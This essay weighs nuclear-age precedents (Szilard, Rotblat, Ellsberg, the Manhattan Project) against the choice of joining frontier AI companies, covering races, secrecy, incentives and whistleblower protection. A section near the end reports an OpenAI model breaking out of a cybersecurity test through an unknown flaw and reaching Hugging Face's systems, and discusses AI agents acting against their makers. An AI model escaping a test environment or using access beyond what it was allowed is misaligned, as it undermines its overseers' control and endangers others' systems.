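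Whether the funder agrees also matters, though most of the evidence comes from cases where the funder did not. The German army and Reagan's missile-defence office both wanted the work done and found other people to do it. The recombinant DNA case is the only clear example of a funder adopting the scientists' limits and enforcing them. President Nixon's decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons shows how much a government can stop when it wants to, but he was not responding to a refusal by the scientists who made them.

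The absence of a wartime rival made restraint easier in 1974 and has done so with mirror life. It was not enough on its own, since Germany was at peace when its army hired the rocket builders. A rival can also encourage some kinds of restraint. In 1940 American physicists agreed to keep their results from Germany because they feared it, although the same fear made them unwilling to stop their research.

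The argument that a pause is easier when little money is at stake rests on the same two examples from biology. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, opened in April 1976, more than a year after Asilomar. In 2024, nobody was selling products made by mirror organisms. A pause on recombinant DNA that began in 1980, when investors were waiting, might have gone differently.

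Both successes in biology involved a small field, a respected group of leaders, no war and little money, so nobody can say which of these made the pauses work, or whether a pause could last if one were missing. Both groups also made limited requests. Berg asked for a delay, and the mirror-life scientists left most of their field open, so their colleagues could agree without giving up their careers.

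## What writers on AI have concluded from these cases

Haydn Belfield wrote *Are you really in a race?* in 2022 because he feared that people who worry about AI would repeat Szilard's and Ellsberg's mistake. He imagined that within a few decades they would come to believe that a careless rival had more than a 10 percent chance of building human-level AI first, and would call for a crash programme. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of national income, this would cost about $84 billion a year. If the rival was not racing, they would have sped up a dangerous technology for nothing.

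Belfield thought the AI safety community already had a mood that could lead to this mistake. At RAND, Ellsberg had felt "the burden of believing we knew more about the dangers ahead" than the generals or the president did. He also loved his colleagues' bluntness, and felt he had found a home when he offered an opinion at an early meeting and the strategist Herman Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong. Belfield had heard people in AI say, as Ellsberg did, that they weren't bothering with a pension.

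### Finding out whether there is a race

Belfield first advises being highly confident that a rival is sprinting before joining a sprint. He suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where the big collections of computer chips are, and what governments spend.

Ord (2022) agrees in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that ignorance can be dangerous. In 1943 some leading American physicists feared that Germany would poison Allied food with radioactive material from a reactor. They knew too little to rule it out, so they began working out which materials their own side could best use as poison. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

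But Ord points out that accurate information can also speed up a race. Before 1942, accurate news of the German project would probably have hurried the Americans. In 1942, accurate news of the American project would very likely have led Germany to expand its own instead of cutting it back. Belfield's advice still makes sense for one side deciding whether to start, but it does not follow that two rivals will slow down if they learn more about each other.

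Belfield told Stefan Schubert, the reader who objected to his choice of cases, that he meant them as cautionary tales, not as evidence of how often such alarms are false. He wanted a machine-learning researcher who knew little history to remember them at the right moment and think, "wait am I in an Ellsberg situation?" He suspected that false alarms are the more common error, because frightened people assume the worst and assuming the worst gets armed forces bigger budgets. The stories are a good reason to look for evidence of a rival, but they don't show how likely it is that one exists.

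By 2026 there was plenty of evidence of a rival. henryaj notes that a Chinese lab had released a free model nearly as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at a fraction of the price, and suspects that American labs started the race they were trying to win. If Hao is right that Chinese investors held back until ChatGPT came out, Belfield's check would have been most useful around 2020. Anyone who makes that check now should also ask whether the rival would be racing if their own side had not started.

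### Secrecy and late safety work

Belfield also tells experts to be careful when somebody stresses secrecy. Secrecy hid the doubts about the missile gap. It also misled insiders such as Ellsberg, who wrote that "my clearances had been my undoing" because secret estimates had kept him and his colleagues busy with an illusory threat. Belfield adds that secrets are glamorous because knowing them makes people feel part of a select group.

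A reader asked whether the AI safety community had the same problem, since MIRI was warning of disaster while keeping much of its research private. Belfield replied that he was concerned about people who say there is a race but will not show the evidence. He did not oppose all secrecy, and he approved of companies that hold a model back while they check how people might misuse it.

Ord's main conclusion about secrets is that they leak. In September 1941 the Soviet agent John Cairncross sent Moscow a summary of the British report on the atomic bomb, at about the time American scientists were learning what was in it. By one Soviet estimate, spies eventually supplied about 10,000 typed pages on the bomb. Ord estimates that even a lab as well guarded as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within two months to two years. Some people had suggested building more powerful AI first and working out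 its safety just before it reached human level, which would work only if the leading group were far enough ahead to stop and do the safety work. Because leaks would leave its rivals right behind it, he thinks safety research has to go on alongside the work of making AI more powerful.

Ord himself raises the main objection, that only the Soviet Union spied this well. It had agents in place before the war and many sympathisers to recruit, including an estimated 150 members of communist cells at Cambridge University. He guesses that spying will stay effective anyway, and suggests that a belief in open technology might now move people to leak as communism once did. RAND's judgement that no company can currently achieve the highest level of security against foreign states supports his guess.

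A better objection to Ord's argument may be that AI could speed up safety research. If AI agents can do this research as quickly as Anthropic's April 2026 experiment suggests, a two-month lead could be worth much more than Ord assumed. But a rival that stole the model could do research just as quickly, and the leading lab would be relying on systems it had not yet shown to be safe.

### How experts keep their power

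Belfield's last lesson is that scientists should not give up their power too easily. A reader called Rohin found this puzzling. He said the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal, and asked what keeping it would have looked like. Belfield replied that experts should not start promoting a project just because it looks inevitable and they hope to shape it. He also said that if they find that there is no race and that they have no influence, they should leave or threaten to.

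Ord notes that the scientists lost their say in policy as early as 1941, when Vannevar Bush told them not to discuss or suggest it. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because much of the most insightful thinking about atomic policy came from scientists. He thinks the government should have commissioned their advice without promising to follow it. That might have produced better ideas, but the reception of the Franck Report suggests that officials would have felt free to ignore them.

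Some AI researchers have gained influence by leaving their companies. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page of career advice for OpenAI's staff, gives two examples. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. These success stories were chosen to encourage others, and they don't show how often people who leave gain influence.

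### Good intentions

In August 2023 the physicist Michael Nielsen spoke before a private screening of the film *Oppenheimer* to an audience that included many people who work on AI. In the published version, *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), he recalls meeting a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 percent. When Nielsen asked why they worked there, they replied, "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

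Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Nielsen thinks both men were morally serious and risked their lives for what they believed, but made a terrible mistake. He takes them as a warning that courage and concern for others can lead to very bad outcomes. Ord reaches a similar conclusion about the atomic scientists as a group. He credits them with foresight and some notable successes, but says they were "not obviously creating good effects overall".

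This advice is incomplete, because Rotblat followed his conscience too. In a later essay, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares Rotblat with another of his heroes, the physicist John Wheeler. Wheeler's brother was killed in Italy in 1944, and Wheeler regretted only that the bomb had not come sooner. Nielsen believes that Rotblat was right, though he is not completely certain, and that Wheeler was wrong to go on to work on the hydrogen bomb.

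People who can't rely on their own sincerity can still ask others to check their work. In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would set fire to the air or the oceans. Arthur Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk this. The physicists calculated that it could not happen. But as Ord points out, the calculation was secret, so no outsider could review it, and the people who made it wanted the bomb to work.

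Their successors, who designed the Bravo test of 1954, got a similar calculation badly wrong. They assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, would add nothing to the explosion. It added more than the form they were counting on, and the bomb was about three times as powerful as they had predicted. Ord suggests that the wartime project should have asked one team to make the best case against going ahead and another to repeat the calculations independently. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken a step in this direction by letting in outside evaluators.

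Well-meaning groups can also do harm by deciding separately. Suppose five careful groups each consider whether to build something. Four conclude that it would do more harm than good, but the fifth is more hopeful and builds it. The most optimistic group thus decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Ord notes that Fermi avoided it in March 1939, when he wanted to publish the Columbia results but accepted a majority vote against publishing. The founders of AI companies have held no such vote, and each new company needed only its own founders to be hopeful.

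### Who pays the experts

Matias draws his lessons from Benjamin Wilson's book on Cold War advisers. He suspects that "safety" and "alignment" are now used the way "stability" was then, as vague words that let whoever defines them steer policy. He suggests asking how an expert got inside knowledge and who gains from what the expert recommends. He is especially wary of warnings about the future. Because governments have rarely used nuclear weapons, officials had to depend on experts' forecasts. He wonders whether well-funded people who warn of an AI apocalypse want to be needed in the same way.

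Who pays an expert does not show whether the expert is right. Szilard was looking for research money when he warned of chain reactions in the 1930s, and chain reactions turned out to be possible. It can even be hard to tell how the money might bias an expert, as with Bethe's consulting for Avco. Matias does apply the same scrutiny to himself, though, and admits that his campaign for independent evaluation of AI is partly about money, since it would create stable jobs for evaluators. If everyone in the argument has an interest, it makes sense to have claims checked by someone whose interest is different.

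In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. In November 2025, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking shares in the company when he might one day have to say that a model was too dangerous to sell. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, because he wanted to donate money and also cared about his own security and his family, but he might give them up later.

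An Anthropic employee replied that the value of their shares affected their judgement much less than their friends, their status and the pleasure of being in the know did. Another reader pointed out that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Many employees plan to give their shares away, and Anthropic has matched early employees' gifts three to one on up to half of their holdings. Employees who plan to donate still have a reason to want the company to do well, because the charity gets more if it does.

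### The case against joining

Critics of working at a frontier lab often start by arguing that the labs have no plan for aligning AI. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no lab has a workable way to align AI that is smarter than people and that one more researcher will not substantially improve the odds. A researcher who did find something important might have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere.

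In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen extends the criticism to people hired to make AI safe. He argues that techniques for controlling a model also make it easier to sell, that managers can move safety researchers to product work, and that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealists and reassure politicians.

Nielsen argues that companies have their own reasons to pay for much of the work on alignment, because customers want models that do as they are told. He calls this "market-supplied safety" and thinks it speeds AI up. He credits the same kind of incentive with helping to cut airline deaths per passenger by a factor of about 50 in 50 years, but he expects it to fail where the harm comes late or falls on people who are not customers. He compares the problem to fire safety, which societies achieve less by making safe matches than by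 changing buildings, materials and alarms, at a cost to the United States of more than $300 billion a year. He thinks safety researchers at labs mostly work on making the models themselves safer, which he likens to making safe matches.

Nielsen took part in the 2015 meeting that founded OpenAI, then declined any further involvement. He still has doubts about that decision and wonders whether building AI systems is the only way to help create a good future.

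The usual reply to people who decline a job is that somebody else will take it, as happened with the German rocket society and Reagan's missile-defence programme. Ellen answers that he wants 80,000 Hours and similar groups to stop recommending the labs, so that a whole community shows its disapproval, rather than individuals declining one at a time. He says he would rather see less talented people take the jobs.

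A comment on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* argues that encouraging the most ethically motivated people to join AI companies has also weakened universities as independent critics and advisers to governments. The American Peace Society lost some of its independence by taking the Carnegie Endowment's money, whereas universities may have lost some of theirs because the people most likely to use it left.

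### The case for joining

Defenders of working at AI labs also cite the atomic bomb. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, and that several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. If so, refusing to work on it would have changed who had the bomb first but would not have prevented it. It is hard to say whether that would have been worse, since the only atomic attacks in history came when one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate.

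In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence took randomly assigned sides on whether it is ethical to work at companies that make AI more capable. A reader complained that both had overlooked the main reason to join, which is that a less careful company will take the lead if careful people refuse to help the most careful one. He compared this with the fear of a Nazi bomb and said that, knowing only what the scientists knew, he would have joined the Manhattan Project.

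Ben, who had to defend joining, set fairly strict conditions. A recruit might have a concrete way to reduce the danger, as some Manhattan Project engineers did by working to make the bomb safer to handle. A recruit might also be able to expose wrongdoing, or become senior enough to warn the public. Ben was less sure about joining just so that opponents of the project kept some power. He thought these opponents should supply less than 5 percent of an organisation's resources, because otherwise they would be doing much of its work.

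Lawrence guessed that of the thousands of people who had joined a lab and cited safety, fewer than ten met any of these conditions. Ben then suggested that recruits publish their red lines in advance, name three outsiders to check on them every quarter, and promise to resign if two of the three told them to. Lawrence doubted that many people would agree to this, or that a lab would hire those who did, but both thought it worth testing. The plan would address a weakness of Robert Wilson's meeting at Los Alamos, where the physicists came away with a reason to continue but no date for reconsidering it.

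Carlsmith accepts much of the critics' case. He thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future, that nobody has an adequate plan, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He supports international limits on building superintelligence, and thinks Anthropic may at some point have to drop out of the race even if its rivals stay in.

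Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself, has said that clear signs that a powerful model wanted to do harm would be enough for him to stop building if he ran an AI company. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause would lead to serious regulation or whether people would laugh and carry on. This question is reasonable, but it has no clear answer in advance, and a company that waits for one will keep building.

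### One recruit, with invented numbers

An example with one recruit makes the dispute between critics and defenders easier to follow. All the numbers are invented, and one point means a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe. The recruit is a good engineer who worries about safety. If she joins the lab, she brings dangerous AI forward by one day, and each day of lost preparation adds c points of risk. Her care on the job removes 6 points. If she declines, the lab hires someone else with probability r, and that person removes only 1 point.

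Suppose c is 10. Her own work then adds 10 points of risk and removes 6, a net increase of 4. A replacement who worked just as fast would add 10 and remove 1, a net increase of 9. If the lab would certainly have hired that person, her joining lowers the risk by 5 points, even though her own work is harmful. If the lab would have hired nobody, her joining raises the risk by 4.

In general, joining lowers the risk by (b − cs) − r(b′ − cs′), where s is the number of days by which she speeds things up, b is the number of points she removes, and s′ and b′ are the same quantities for the replacement. The table gives the result for three values of c, with a plus sign where joining makes a catastrophe less likely. The slower replacement speeds things up by only half a day.

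| Risk added per day (c) | No replacement (r = 0) | Equally fast replacement, half the time (r = 0.5) | Equally fast replacement, always (r = 1) | Slower replacement, always (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | +2 | +3.5 | +5 | +3 |
| 10 points | −4 | +0.5 | +5 | 0 |
| 20 points | −14 | −4.5 | +5 | −5 |

The result depends mostly on c, the harm from losing a day. If c is below 6, she should join whatever the value of r, the chance that someone else would otherwise take the job, because her care outweighs the time lost through her work. Above 6, the case for joining depends on that replacement. If the replacement would be equally fast, joining helps only if r is more than 44 percent when c is 10, or 74 percent when c is 20. If the replacement would be slower, joining may not help even if r is 100 percent. Someone who says "they would have hired somebody anyway" is therefore also assuming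 that the replacement would have been nearly as productive.

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours questions both assumptions. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent, which would make r low. The person who gets the offer will also probably do the job better than the next candidate, which is bad if the job is harmful. The organization still thinks a lab may be the best place for some people, particularly in safety, security or policy, but advises against most work whose main effect is to speed up AI.

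Nobody has measured c, and 80,000 Hours argues that it might be small or even negative. If AI research slows while the world keeps making chips, a later breakthrough could run on far more computing power and leave people less time to react. Ellen replies that chip production grows largely because the labs buy chips, so slowing the labs would also slow that growth.

The recruit should also count the good she could do elsewhere. If she could remove 3 points by working outside the labs, every figure in the table falls by 3, and the +2 at the top left becomes −1. Ben and Lawrence also disagreed about how good these alternatives were. Lawrence thought that most people good enough for a lab had better options. Ben guessed that the labs employed about 200 people on safety and policy and that independent groups could not hire them all, so most would otherwise work at an ordinary technology or trading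 firm.

Some people will reject the whole calculation. 80,000 Hours says there is a strong common-sense case against doing work one believes is harmful, even if somebody else would do it. The calculation also leaves out how a decision changes the person who makes it. Rotblat did not expect his leaving Los Alamos to affect whether the Allies built or used the bomb, so a table like this one would have valued leaving at about zero. Nielsen thinks leaving may have made him the person who later ran the Pugwash conferences.

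## Where AI companies differ from the historical cases

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for papers and reports in English. She kept those that engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI.

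She sorts them by the problem they address. Some, including Grace's and Ord's, study how people handled the bomb in its first years. Others borrow ideas about rivalry between states, such as a proposal that countries deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening one another's AI infrastructure. A third group seeks models for international bodies and treaties, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a fourth draws lessons for domestic safety rules from how nuclear power is regulated.

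Critics of these works say that AI is too unlike a bomb. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even if the two things are not closely similar. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show which policies would fail for AI, and make bold proposals easier to discuss because governments once considered similar ones. Her selection of works somewhat favours this conclusion, because she left out those that made no recommendations and so probably missed some authors who had found nothing to learn from the comparison.

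Her answer also suits diplomats better than people deciding whether to take a job. A diplomat can learn from a failed treaty even if software is nothing like uranium. The warning for recruits is that people who join a dangerous project for a good reason often stay after that reason has gone, and have little say in how others use what they build. That warning applies to AI only if the people who build it face similar pressures.

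### Who controls the work

The army owned the atomic bomb, and the scientists could only ask the army to listen to them. AI, by contrast, mostly belongs to companies. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) cite a count showing that companies built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two.

Anthropic's founders still have a great deal of control. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. A separate trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Szilard never had anything like this power over the bomb,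 so the warning about losing control is weaker for founders. It remains about as strong for an ordinary engineer, whose special employee shares carry votes on only a few subjects.

The state can still punish a company that refuses it, although the company can challenge the punishment in court. A wartime laboratory could not have sued the army over how it used a bomb. In August 2026 a judge struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and blocked the government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says this designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. One of the three appeals judges dissented, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply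 chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The warning is stronger for AI companies because their staff have a financial stake in what they build. The physicists at Los Alamos had careers to protect, but they owned no share of the bomb. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, Newsweek, 2026) values the staff's shares and options at close to $250 billion at the offer price. It cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million each. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*), which would leave each of them with about $4 billion on Cameron's figures.

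### A product instead of a weapon

Someone can join an AI company without wanting anybody to have a weapon. The same models help people write software, design drugs and run businesses, so refusing to build them means giving up benefits that a bomb did not offer. This weakens the comparison with Los Alamos but strengthens the one with Alfred Nobel, who worked on guns while people used his dynamite to dig tunnels.

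However, an employee of an AI company can't easily choose to do only the peaceful part of the work. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. No such step separates a model that helps chemists find medicines from one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent. Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thinks people exaggerate how clear the nuclear line was. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory…*, she finds that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where the line lay. Governments settled where to draw it by negotiation, and they might do the same for AI. Anthropic tried to draw a line in its contract with the Pentagon, and the appeals court treated its restrictions as a reason to think Claude might be unreliable in military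 operations.

A company selling a product also never reaches an obvious moment to stop. The atomic scientists reached one when Germany surrendered, though almost none of them stopped. An AI company has customers to keep and a next model to train. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. In his reading of the filing, the company's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The warning about momentum therefore applies more strongly to AI than it did to the bomb.

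### Leaving and speaking

Most of the senior scientists on the bomb were civilians who could have declined the work. Isidor Rabi turned down a senior post at Los Alamos because he thought radar mattered more for winning the war. Speaking about the work was much harder than declining it. Rotblat had to keep his reason for leaving the project to himself, and a box containing his research notes and letters disappeared on the train from Washington to New York.

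OpenAI used to threaten departing employees' shares to get them to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, with nearly $2 million at stake, and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders describes resigning after three years on OpenAI's safety teams. He had meant to leave quietly to avoid making things harder for colleagues who stayed, but the agreement, which OpenAI had kept secret from current staff, destroyed his remaining trust in the company. He wrote about it publicly.

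The law still gives little protection to AI company employees who warn of dangers. Sayidali and colleagues explain that most American whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking, while many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are legal. California protects a warning about an AI risk only if the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A bill before Congress in August 2026 would have protected employees who reported any "substantial and specific" danger to the public. By then, OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objection, which outsiders can't easily verify.

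AI researchers can leave and speak far more freely than Rotblat could. They can also meet colleagues at rival companies, sign public letters and read one another's complaints. Secrecy was a large part of why the atomic scientists did not organise sooner, so the warning that insiders will be isolated applies less to AI researchers. Those who stay silent also have less of an excuse. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether many of its staff would now leave. If they do, it will be hard to tell whether they had stayed for the money or simply no longer need a job.

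### Needing the model in order to study it

The atomic scientists could use calculations to rule out a bomb igniting the atmosphere three years before they had one to test. Saunders places such calculations near the top of his ranking of evidence that a technology is safe, but he thinks researchers probably can't do them for AI because nobody understands the systems well enough. Researchers therefore have to test real models, and some faults may appear only in the most capable ones.

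Bomb design has no clear counterpart to AI safety researchers' need for inside access. Some engineers at Los Alamos made the bomb safer to handle, which they could not have done from outside. But a physicist who wanted to prevent nuclear war did not need to build a bigger bomb to learn how. Rotblat studied fallout without a security clearance. This difference is the best reason to think that the warning against joining is weaker for AI safety researchers than it was for physicists.

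People can get access to a lab's models without working for the lab, as METR's evaluators have at Anthropic, though they need Anthropic's permission. Researchers can also study a capable model without anyone building a stronger one. Saunders suggests that a lab could stop making its models more intelligent, have the same staff make them more reliable, and still have a product to sell. Anthropic, however, wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. The need for access is therefore a much better argument for doing safety research at a lab than for doing capabilities work there.

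### When the system itself is the danger

Apart from accidents, an atomic bomb is dangerous because somebody may decide to use it. People could misuse AI too, but AI agents could also act against their makers' intentions. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear technology, lists this among the irreversible risks. Agents have begun to act this way on a small scale. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports on a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

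A danger of this kind weakens the argument for racing and strengthens the warning against it. Szilard feared a German bomb because Hitler would have it. If a system may escape anyone's control, it matters less who builds it first. In the invented example of the physicist in 1939, who saw a 50 percent chance of a rival bomb, building avoided 50 units of harm on average and caused 20. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 units at stake come from the system's own behaviour and would follow whoever built it. Being first then avoids only 40 units, which the 50 percent chance reduces to 20 on average. Building causes as much harm as it avoids, so the case for it disappears.

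The labs can reply that a careful builder would make the system behave better. If that halved those 60 units, being first would avoid 70, or 35 on average, and building would be worthwhile again. Engineers can work on a flaw in a model in a way that nobody at Los Alamos could work on Truman's decision. This difference therefore helps the inside-influence argument but hurts the race argument. Both arguments depend on how much safer one lab's models are than another's.

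People also accept larger risks now. Saunders thinks the first atomic test would probably not have gone ahead if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been even one in a thousand. Dario Amodei's estimate of the chance that civilisation collapses is at least a hundred times as high.

### The historical cases side by side

The table puts the main cases to four questions. Its entries are judgements, and historians dispute several of them.

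| Case | Was the stated reason true? | Did they influence the outcome? | Could they have left? | What happened to the movement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel, 1887–96 | Unproven: the weapons of 1914 did not prevent war, but were weaker than he imagined | On weapons, yes; on peace, mainly through his prize | Yes | It gained money and prestige |
| German Social Democrats, 1914 | Partly: Russia had mobilised, but Germany invaded Belgium | Not on the credits, which would have passed anyway | Yes, at the risk of a ban | The party split and the International collapsed |
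| Lloyd George, 1914–16 | Yes: Germany had invaded Belgium | Yes, on munitions | Yes; two ministers resigned | The Liberals split |
| Carnegie Endowment, 1917 | No: victory did not bring lasting peace | Little: Wilson already wanted a league | Yes | Dissenters founded new groups |
| Szilard, 1939–45 | Reasonable in 1939, but Germany never built a bomb | Disputed | Yes | Scientists won civilian control, but not international control |
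| Rotblat, 1939–44 | The same | Little on the bomb, more on later arms control | Yes, and he did | He helped to found Pugwash |
| Ellsberg, 1958–61 | No: the Soviet Union had four missiles, not hundreds | Little on how many missiles America built | Yes | He did not yet belong to one |
| Bethe, 1950–72 | Partly: the Soviet Union did build a hydrogen bomb | Probably little on the bomb; some on the treaties | Yes; he had refused once | Arms control gained, disarmament lost ground |
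| JASON's barrier, 1966 | No: the bombing of the North went on | The army got the invention without the restraint | Yes; Kistiakowsky did | Critics of the war attacked the group |

Almost everyone in the table could have resigned, but few did. Freedom to resign is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. This matters for AI companies because their employees are freer to leave. The people in the table varied more in their influence. Lloyd George made a large difference to shell production, and Bethe's work on the treaties probably had some effect. People more often influenced how well a weapon worked than whether anyone used it.

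### What a few famous cases can show

The nine rows are not all independent cases, since three come from the First World War and three concern men who worked on the same atomic bomb. Hatz cites a similar complaint from Zaidi and Dafoe, that the nuclear age is a sample of one.

Fame distorts the sample further, an objection Schubert raised to Belfield. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people join weapons projects because they fear a rival, and half of them are right to. Mistakes make better stories, so writers cover 40 of the 50 people who were mistaken but only 10 of the 50 who were right. A reader of those 50 stories would conclude that such fears are wrong 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50 percent.

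People who refuse are even easier to miss. A comment on *Remembering Joseph Rotblat* names the physicists Franco Rasetti and Lise Meitner as people who would not work on the bomb at all, but Rasetti seldom appears in these comparisons. Rotblat's own story apparently became public only when he published it in 1985 (Wellerstein, 2012, *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*). Without that account, writers on AI might not have their favourite example of a scientist who left.

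Historians also disagree about what would have happened if people had acted differently, even where they agree on the events, and these disagreements can't be settled by experiment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) quotes Arvin Quist's view that the German programme might have been significantly different if its scientists had known the American results on graphite. Grace thought keeping such results secret may have made little difference.

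The right precedent may change too. Hatz found that early writers on AI mostly studied the 1940s, while recent ones look more to later treaties and inspections. She suspects that AI may develop faster than researchers can choose a period to compare it with.

People judging the atomic scientists today know that Germany had no bomb, but someone deciding whether to join an AI company in 2026 has no comparable hindsight. Even Rotblat, writing with hindsight forty years after he left Los Alamos, said that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently if a similar situation arose.
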